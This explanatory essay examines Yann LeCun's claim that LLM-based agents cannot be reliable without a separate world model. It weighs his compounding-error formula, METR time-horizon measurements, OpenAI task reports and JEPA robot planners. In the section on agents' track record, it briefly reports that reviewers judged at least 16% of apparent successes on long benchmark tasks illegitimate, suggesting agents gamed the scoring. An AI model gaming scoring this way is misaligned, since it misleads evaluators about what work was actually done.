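# Yann LeCun's objection to AI agents built on language models

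## What LeCun claims about agents built on language models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that AI agents built on large language models cannot be reliable because they choose actions without first predicting the results. In his view, a reliable agent would use a model of the world it acts in to predict the results of several possible actions, then choose among them.

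A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Its output is autoregressive, which means that it produces one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with software tools, taking an action, reading the result and then acting again.

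Suppose someone in New York asks an agent to book a trip to Paris. The model writes a request to a flight-search tool, which returns a list of fares. The list is added to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, perhaps an order for the cheapest seat, as a string of tokens, the same way it writes any other text.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, summarizes a world model as "state, action, next state". Given the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, the model predicts the state at time t + 1, so s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). For the trip, the state might include the traveller's calendar and budget and the available seats and hotel rooms. The action might be buying a non-refundable ticket. In the next state, the traveller has less money and fixed dates, and there may be no affordable room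 in Paris on those nights.

Planning means using such predictions to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) uses the example of a trip from his NYU office to Paris, planned at several levels. At the top level, the goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, which requires choosing an airline. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal at the level below, which requires choosing between a taxi and a train. Getting down to the street is a goal at a still lower level.

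### His statements since 2025

LeCun described the architecture he favours in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and his remarks on agents mostly draw on it. According to the partial transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told a Paris audience in February 2025, while still chief AI scientist at Meta, that AI needs systems that learn world models from sensory input and plan actions to fulfil an objective.

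LeCun gave more technical detail in a session that July, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes. An LLM runs its input through a fixed number of layers and then emits a token, so every token gets the same amount of computation. If the answer has to be a bare yes or no, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. People imagine scenarios for as long as a problem requires, and LeCun wants machines that do the same, "searching for an answer, not just computing it". His yes-or-no example is weaker now, because current models write out long stretches of working before they answer and so can spend more computation on harder questions.

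On 10 September 2025, LeCun gave a seminar at NYU titled "JEPA, World Models, Planning, and the Future of AI" (*CILVR Seminar*, 2025). JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is his proposed method for learning a world model. It is a network that predicts an abstract summary of missing or future data and leaves out the details.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs on this thesis. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that within weeks he was in fundraising talks that would value the company at about $3.5 billion. By April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion. He therefore has a financial stake in the argument, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and the other LLM developers who reject it.

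On the Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025, LeCun complained that LLM agents need large amounts of human data to copy and are still not reliable enough. He was blunter in January 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that an agent acting in the world cannot work reliably without a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and that without one it will inevitably make mistakes. At Davos the same month, he said he could not imagine building agentic systems without this predictive ability (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

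"Inevitably" sounds stronger than it is. Every agent makes some mistakes, a human travel agent included, and so would a planner whose world model was slightly off. What matters is how many, on which tasks and at what cost, and LeCun attached no number to "reliable" in either place. (He has a separate argument, about small errors multiplying over a long output, that does come with a formula.)

In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun made a slightly more cautious factual claim than before but criticized the practice more harshly. He said that "almost none" of the current agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without that ability is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might even be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

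LeCun made the claim most categorically in *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview by Annelies Gamble, who notes in her write-up that AMI Labs is a portfolio company of the investor Zetta. He told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, and that building a system that can is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". He added that he did not understand how people could even think of building agents without this ability.

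### Two ways to build an agent

One of the Brown slides, headed "Two ways to build an agentic system", summarizes the dispute. LeCun takes his labels from psychology, where System 1 is quick, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

A System 1 agent maps a state directly to an action, a = π(s), where π is the rule the network has learned. LeCun writes that this design has "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and that it is how LLM-based agents work "(or don't work)". A System 2 agent starts from a task objective, which scores how well a final state meets the goal. It proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the outcome, and scores that outcome. It keeps adjusting the sequence until the score is good enough, subject to fixed safety constraints that LeCun calls guardrail objectives. He writes that the agents of AMI Labs work this way. The slide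 compares a rival's product with his own, and it is fair to read it with that in mind.

In the trip example, the System 1 agent finds a cheap non-refundable fare and buys it because people usually do in that context. It then searches for hotels and finds that a trade fair has filled the city. An LLM agent reads the result of each action, so it does learn this, but only after it has paid for the ticket. The System 2 agent would have tried the purchase in its model first, predicted that it would have a ticket and nowhere to sleep, and moved on to other dates. LeCun's objection concerns this difference between learning an action's result afterward and predicting it beforehand. The difference matters a great deal for a non-refundable ticket but hardly at all for a search query, which the agent can easily repeat.

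The slide gives a cruder picture of how LLM agents work than LeCun's longer interviews do. He told Manyika that there is "no search in a pure LLM", but then described systems that are "no longer pure LLMs", in which an LLM generates many candidate sequences and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun agreed when Manyika called this a form of search.

That admission weakens his objection less than it might seem to, because a system can draft five itineraries and choose the highest-scoring one without predicting that the hotels will be full. Search improves the choice of action only to the extent that the scores match what would really happen, and LeCun questions where the knowledge needed to score actions accurately would come from.

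### A strong claim and a narrow one

LeCun's remarks support a broad claim and a much narrower one, and he shifts between them. The broad claim is that no agent built on an LLM can reliably do anything that requires planning. The narrow claim is that LLMs fail on continuous, noisy, physical data, such as video, robot sensor data or readings from a jet engine.

LeCun also makes a separate forecast that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, he explained that he calls them a "dead end" for that purpose, and he also called them useful. An agent could book trips without error for years and still be nowhere near human-level intelligence. At Davos, Kahn reported, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also described today's systems as "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, though he thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough,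 while Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year. According to Quanta Magazine, Hassabis and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio share LeCun's belief that AI needs world models. That does not mean either of them thinks an LLM agent must be unreliable without a separate world model.

The strong claim assumes that an agent that cannot predict consequences will be unreliable, and that LLMs cannot predict consequences. The first assumption is convincing where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, but much weaker where an agent can try something, look at the result and undo it. Many airline tickets can be refunded for a fee, and a careful agent could check the hotels before buying a ticket.

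The second premise is about what LLMs can do, and LeCun's own wording weakens it. Before it buys anything, an LLM can write that the fare is non-refundable and that it should look for a room first. This appears to be a prediction about an action, made in words. LeCun told Gamble that such written reasoning, known as chain of thought, is "a very, very inefficient way" of forcing a token predictor to approximate reasoning. He may well be right about the inefficiency, but the strong claim requires that LLMs be unable to make such predictions at all. Even a slow and expensive prediction that the hotels are full would still save the traveller's money.

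The strong claim could also become true by definition. In July 2025 LeCun said that some systems will reach human-level intelligence and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". Six months later he told MIT Technology Review that the newest systems are already more than pure LLMs, because they combine an LLM, which acts as a sort of orchestrator, with perception systems and code that solves particular problems. If every addition that makes an agent more reliable also stops it from counting as an LLM agent, no LLM agent will ever be reliable, but people who buy and deploy agents will learn nothing from that. The claim is worth testing only if it covers the agents that companies actually sell, including these additions.

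LeCun has a better argument for the narrow claim. A language model cannot know which word comes next, but it can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, because the vocabulary is finite. LeCun told Manyika that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because the mathematics is intractable. He gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when it is let go, but nobody can predict the exact direction, let alone every pixel of the next image. A network that has to predict all of this uses its resources on unpredictable detail. LeCun says he tried to predict video pixel by pixel for about ten years and failed.

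He supports this by comparing the amount of data an LLM and a child take in. According to his Brown slides, a typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear what it establishes, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before and a raw byte count includes that repetition. The comparison makes it plausible that text leaves out much of what a child knows about falling pens. It has very little to do with booking flights, which an agent does through websites and forms.

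### The exception for code and mathematics

LeCun has fairly consistently granted that LLMs work well in two domains, mathematics and coding. In July 2025 he called mathematics "a special case, or perhaps coding", because there people write their thinking down as they go. He told Gamble that in both fields the manipulation of symbols is itself "the substrate of reasoning". Proofs and programs are made of symbols, so a system that handles symbols well works on them directly and has no hidden physical world to get wrong. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he again said LLMs handle sequences of symbols well at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news portal's account of a Korea Herald story, reports that he said much the same in Seoul on 12 October: next-word prediction excels at programming and mathematics, where sequences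 are predictable, but most information about the real world is far harder to predict.

This is a large exception. Writing software is one of the main uses of LLM agents, and it involves long chains of actions with consequences, such as a change to one file that breaks another. If LLM agents can be reliable at writing software, a separate world model is not a general requirement for reliable agents, and the strong claim, as LeCun stated it to Gamble, is false.

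LeCun also told Manyika that programs and proofs can be run and checked, so a developer can build a system that rates its own outputs during training, while most other tasks need a person to judge which answers are good. The success of LLMs in these fields may be explained just as well by how quickly and easily mistakes can be found as by the fields' use of symbols.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the Paris trip. If code is an exception because it consists of symbols, booking travel should be about as easy for an LLM agent as programming, since fares, dates and confirmation codes are symbols too. If code is an exception because it can be checked, booking travel should be harder, because no test can show whether a traveller will put up with a five-hour wait in Reykjavik, and nobody can rerun a purchase the way a programmer reruns a test. LeCun says LLMs are "never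 going to get there" on everyday tasks that take some common sense and planning. He therefore rules out much ordinary office work that LLM agents should be able to do, given his reason for exempting code.

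## Whether small errors add up to failure on long tasks

LeCun's other argument against agents built on LLMs is that small errors compound. If each token has some chance of going wrong, a long enough output is almost certain to contain a fatal mistake. LeCun gives the formula in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), the slides for his September 2025 seminar at NYU. In them, he calls autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and writes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

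### The formula and its assumptions

The slide shows all possible outputs as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the correct part. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the second token has the same chance, both stay inside with probability (1 − e)². For n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

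LeCun states one assumption on the slide, that errors are independent. The formula also requires that every token have the same error rate and that later tokens never correct an output that has gone wrong.

With an error rate of 1% per step, an output of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time, and an output of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. If the system checks its work and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.1%. Success then rises to about 90% over 100 steps, but is only 37% over 1,000. Repairing errors at this fixed rate allows outputs ten times longer for the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with length. To keep 90% success over 1,000 steps, the system would have to repair 99 errors in 100.

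An LLM cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong, redo it, and still reach the right answer. So e should count only the mistakes that are never corrected. Whether an agent can correct a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. The formula fits buying a non-refundable ticket to Paris much better than it fits searching for flights, and booking a trip involves many searches but only a few purchases.

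LeCun's slide also gives no value for e, the error rate per token. Under the formula, half of all outputs are still correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is nearly 700,000 tokens if the error rate is one in a million. Without a measured error rate, the formula cannot be used to predict whether failure sets in after a paragraph or after a month of work.

### Are some tokens riskier than others?

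Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token is equally risky. Most tokens, they argue, follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already settled. A few carry the real decisions, such as a factual claim, a logical operator or a change of topic. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If k of the n tokens are decisive, their model is

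P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on decisive tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 decisive ones, a 1% error rate on those and no errors elsewhere. It comes out correct about 40% of the time, against 0.004% under LeCun's formula.

That is a huge difference, but if the share of decisive tokens stays at 9%, a 10,000-token task would have 900 of them, and success would fall to about 0.01%. The reply therefore depends on k growing more slowly than n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success declines only as a power of the length, and if k levels off, success stops declining. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slow growth as a hypothesis, reasoning that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the share of decisive tokens as small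 and stable, which would make k grow in proportion to n and success decline exponentially again.

They acknowledge that the model synthesizes other people's findings and that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The model gives a good reason to doubt LeCun's curve but does not establish which curve real language models follow.

There is firmer evidence that errors can be corrected. When researchers sampled several solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school math problems and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when separate attempts make different mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then contains the same mistake.

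### Experiments and theory on LeCun's side

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as tasks get longer and found a worse decline than LeCun predicted. It tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one simple operation many times. The three tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a short multiplication table. Every problem had only one right answer, the models had no tools, and there were usually 100 problems at each length.

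Independent errors would have produced the smooth exponential decline of LeCun's formula, but the data ruled out that pattern for all 19 curves the team fitted. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on short strings and then dropped sharply on longer ones. The length at which a model got half the problems right ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task.

The error rate per step rises as the output gets longer. In one formula that fits the data, each extra step multiplies the rate by a factor between 1.003 and 1.10. A factor of 1.01 makes the error rate per step 2.7 times higher in an output of 100 steps than in an output of one. Hou and colleagues do not know why the rate rises. Their result supports LeCun's conclusion about long outputs but contradicts the assumption he derived it from, that errors at different steps are independent.

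It is less clear how much this matters for agents. When the team split the Pauli problems in two and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro separately for each part, the sharp drop in accuracy moved from about 80 steps to 136, and with three parts it moved to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, because it often introduced errors into correct parts when combining them. An agent with a code tool can avoid the problem even more easily, since a few lines of code will shift letters in a string of any length.

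The experiment is good evidence against asking a model for one very long unbroken reply, but agents do much of their work in shorter pieces, with results from tools in between.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) assumes that at every step a model has at least a fixed probability ε of making an intolerable error, and that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. It proves that the chance of an acceptable output then decays exponentially with the output's length L, to at most e^(−εL), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Smaller errors made earlier can reduce the chance further. Unlike LeCun's formula, the proof does not require errors to be independent. But its two assumptions are the ones most in dispute, so it cannot settle whether the reliability of real agents decays this way.

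According to Majumdar, most tokens in a computer program depend mainly on their neighbours, so a checker can catch a missing bracket close to where it occurs. In a poem, though, any line may affect any other, so a checker cannot properly judge the first half before the second is written. A perfect checker that corrects errors as it finds them slows the decay, and Majumdar argues that code has something close to such a checker. This fits the suggestion that LLMs do well at programming because programs are easy to check.

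But the evidence for this contrast between code and poetry is thin. The measurements cover five datasets and stretches of only 32 tokens. The theorem about earlier errors shows that the extra loss they cause is at most exponential for code and at least exponential for poetry. Both bounds could hold even if code did no better than poetry.

The same paper describes a limit that doesn't depend on task length. No model can reliably supply what a request leaves undetermined. If a traveller asks for a nice hotel, an agent may have to ask what "nice" means, and such information raises the limit. Majumdar's proof holds for any architecture, so the limit would also apply to a planner with a world model.

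### The record of agents

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an agent on each task, normally six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, and agents often finish several times faster than a person would.

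METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

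That is roughly a thirtyfold increase in 20 months, and the models still write one token at a time, so the error rate in March 2025 was not a fixed property of autoregressive generation. This refutes the claim that LLM agents must fail at some modest task length unless they are redesigned. It leaves the formula itself standing, because the formula allows any horizon if e is small enough, and a human who makes occasional uncorrected mistakes will also eventually fail on a long enough job.

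METR's estimates are less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. For the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on that set's tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, which suggests that agents gamed the scoring. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, so these particular problems may not affect it. Even half that figure would be about 16 times the one from March 2025.

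A bigger reservation is that the tasks are tidy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, well specified and mostly scored by machine, and that agents do worse on messier work. METR also excludes jobs that someone could easily split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The letter-shifting problems of Hou and colleagues are not long tasks by that standard. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another fault.

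OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, which Udinmwen (2026) calls complex inference coding in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

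If accumulated small errors were the main cause of failure, agents should fail at similar rates on tasks of similar length. A spread this wide suggests that the kind of work matters at least as much as the number of steps. The low score also fits poorly with LeCun's position, because it is in coding, which he exempts from his criticism.

OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so most of these successes were not unaided. The percentages are estimates, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. However, they come from real work, which METR's tasks only approximate.

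### From half the time to nearly every time

An agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is useful for tracking progress. But a 50% success rate is too low for work such as booking travel, and an agent with a long horizon at 50% can have a short one at 99%.

A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). This is LeCun's formula with hours in place of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents' success rates fall this way, with h as the half-life. The table applies the model to METR's figures for March 2025 and November 2026. The 50% row contains METR's measurements, and the other rows are illustrations calculated from the model.

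| Success rate | Task length if the 50% horizon is 50 minutes | Task length if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 23 minutes |

An agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time might be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The technology is improving fast, but in both columns the task length at 99% reliability is about a seventieth of the length at 50%.

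METR's published time horizons suggest that assuming a constant failure rate overestimates how reliable agents are on shorter tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success. According to Metavert, METR has since lowered the first figure to about 12 hours. Even from that lower figure, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of almost four hours, far more than the roughly one hour METR reported.

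A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

This is hard to reconcile with errors piling up at random. If they did, GPT-5 would pass nearly every two-hour task about half the time. When it fails a task every time, it seems not to know how to do it, and neither a retry nor a majority vote will fix that. On the tasks it always passes, it either makes no errors or corrects them before the end. A company that could tell in advance which tasks belong in which group would get far more dependable work from the same agent than the 50% figure implies.

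Agents look much less reliable on real requests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. Its ratios imply that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolation is more than a hundred times higher. If the failure rate were constant, 46% success on a three-hour task would imply an 80% horizon of around 50 minutes at OpenAI, so success again drops more steeply than the simple model predicts.

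Such low figures could have causes other than accumulating errors. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the requests may be impossible. If one in five were impossible or hopelessly vague, even an otherwise perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, however short or long the tasks were. The internal data are good evidence that agents often fail on ordinary work, but weaker evidence about why they fail.

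METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If that holds, agents will eventually become highly reliable on long tasks, but with a delay. In the constant-rate model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would be 99% reliable on today's 27-hour tasks in about 22 months. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and relies on a model that already seems to overestimate the 80% horizon, so the delay could easily be longer.

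METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its usual six runs per task are too few to tell 99% reliability from 90%, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all six more than half the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a given task, a tester would need about 300 consecutive successful runs.

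## Whether reliable agents need a separate world model

To make agents more reliable, LeCun proposes a planner that predicts the results of its actions before it takes any of them. Researchers have built small versions, mostly for robot arms and simulated block-pushing games. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes one that LeCun helped build at Meta, which controls a real robot arm.

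### How the planner chooses an action

Suppose the arm has to pick up a cup. The planner has a camera image of the current scene and a goal image in which the gripper is holding the cup.

1. A neural network called the encoder turns each image into a long list of numbers, its representation.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate sequences of movements at random.
3. For each candidate, a second network, the predictor, computes the representation that should follow the first movement. It uses that result to predict the next one, and so on.
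4. The planner measures how far the last predicted representation is from the goal's.
5. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones similar to them and scores those, for several rounds.
6. The arm makes the first movement of the resulting sequence. The camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again.

Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. As a formula, the planner looks for

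(a₁*, …, a_T*) = argmin over a₁, …, a_T of ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖

where ẑ₀ = E(x), ẑ_t = P(ẑ_(t−1), a_t) and z_g = E(x_g)

Here x is the current image, x_g the goal image, E the encoder and P the predictor. The movement at step t is a_t, and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The predicted representation after t movements is ẑ_t. The double bars stand for the distance between two representations, and "argmin" means the sequence that makes this distance smallest. (LeCun's full design adds guardrail objectives to the distance, which this formula lacks.)

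### Why it predicts representations

When several futures are possible, as with LeCun's falling pen, a model that predicts every pixel of the next camera image produces a blur, because the safest guess for each pixel is an average of the possibilities. A JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep useful ones, such as the position of a cup.

That freedom creates a problem in training. Suppose the only aim is to reduce the prediction error,

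L_pred = ‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖²

where z_(t+1) is the encoder's representation of the image that actually came next. The two networks can bring this error to zero by giving every image the same representation. The future is then perfectly predictable, but a cup looks the same as an empty table. Researchers call this collapse.

V-JEPA 2 avoids it by taking the targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Training never adjusts the copy directly to make its targets easier to predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that theorists only partly understand why this works, and they use an explicit penalty instead:

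L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of representations and λ, normally 0.1, is the weight of the penalty. SIGReg projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. Identical representations have no spread, so they receive a heavy penalty.

### What the planners have done

The V-JEPA 2 team trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and having the network predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the gripper's movements. The team did not label this data with the arm's task or whether it succeeded. They tested the planner on arms in two labs that do not appear in the data, running each task ten times in each lab.

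The V-JEPA 2 team compared its model with Octo, a network that maps images directly to movements and learned by imitating recorded robot runs. Octo is close to what LeCun calls a System 1 agent. It had trained on over a million robot runs before the team trained it further on the dataset that supplied about 23,000 runs for V-JEPA 2.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
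| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that planning with a learned model can beat imitation, even with far less robot data. The rates are rough, because with 20 trials an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

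The second comparison was with Cosmos, a video-generation model that the team used inside the same planning loop. In one lab, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Predicting representations also saved a lot of computation. V-JEPA 2 chose each movement in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes to consider a tenth as many candidates.

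But the planner had to do little planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate images, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. These images broke the task into stages, which LeCun's hierarchical planner is supposed to do itself. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the task would need longer planning without them. They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

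LeWorldModel is a much smaller system, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a planner built on a large pretrained image encoder. Its prediction error also spikes when an object in a simulation suddenly jumps to another place. But it can plan only over short horizons, and it did worse than two rival planners on the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

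LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has added little to this record so far. It had no product in early June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September its vice president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. The case for these planners therefore depends on research papers, and some of the least favorable results come from LeCun's own collaborators.

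### How easily the planners break

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested several planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They reported the results in *stable-worldmodel*, a late-May preprint that LeCun co-authored. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time under conditions like those it had trained on, and 50.8% of the time in a different test setup. Changing the colour of the block cut success to 22%, and changing the background colour cut it to 6%, although the physics stayed the same.

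The size of a planner's prediction error turned out to be a poor guide to whether its plan worked. Another planner, trained only on recorded data, had a success rate of just 12% on Push-T. The researchers suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the data, for which its predictions were wrong. This is a general hazard of planning with an imperfect model, because a search for the best-scoring actions will also find actions that score well only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

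Planning with LeWorldModel did not always beat imitation. It scored 94% on Push-T, compared with 75% for an imitation policy, but on a task with a robot arm and a cube it scored 72%, compared with 84% for imitation.

The other late-May preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), is more encouraging, though its guarantee is limited. It proves that training of this kind can recover the true variables behind an image, such as an object's position, up to a rotation. Any nonlinear distortion makes successive representations less alike, so training removes it. If the planning objective also ignores rotation, a plan that is best in the learned representation is also best in the real world.

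The proof assumes that the variables are independent and that each follows a bell curve. No other distribution gives the same guarantee within the class of worlds the paper covers. The availability of a hotel room, which is either free or taken, doesn't follow a bell curve. A JEPA might still learn such a variable well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Later work has found further weaknesses and some fixes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that a standard JEPA collapses when actions affect only a small part of the image, and that also training the network to identify the action taken prevents this. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), a model failed in mazes it had not seen when it was kept fixed, but succeeded when it kept adjusting to new observations.

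There is also some evidence that JEPA encoders handle degraded images better than the alternatives. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) used corrupted or partly hidden images to compare planners that differed only in their encoder. The planner with V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, compared with 12 and 1 for planners with two other encoders, but it still failed more than half the time.

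### Planners compound errors too

In LeCun's Brown slides, the world model runs "auto-regressively", the property he blames for the unreliability of LLMs. Its errors can therefore also carry forward from one prediction to the next, and both the V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel papers report that predictions get worse the further ahead they go. Searching for a good sequence of actions also gets harder with more steps, because with ten possible movements per step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and ten billion sequences of ten.

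The planner limits the effect of its errors by observing again after every one or two movements. An LLM agent gets the same benefit when it reads the result of a search or a test before its next action.

A fresh observation can't undo a non-refundable purchase, however, so replanning helps a planner least where foresight matters most.

### Whether LLM agents already have a world model

LeCun's criticism assumes that an agent without a separate world model has no world model at all. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture.

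The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action sometimes leads to a certain outcome, and the agent will try it 100 times. The agent's first move commits it to aiming for either at most 60 such outcomes or more than 60, and a competent agent picks whichever is more likely. An observer can estimate the probability of the outcome by varying the threshold and seeing where the agent switches, so the agent's behaviour must already contain that information.

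Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and about 0.24 when n = 11.

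The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 and the other values stay at 0.1 and 101, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat a 1% risk of disaster as zero. The paper also proves that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not have learned a world model.

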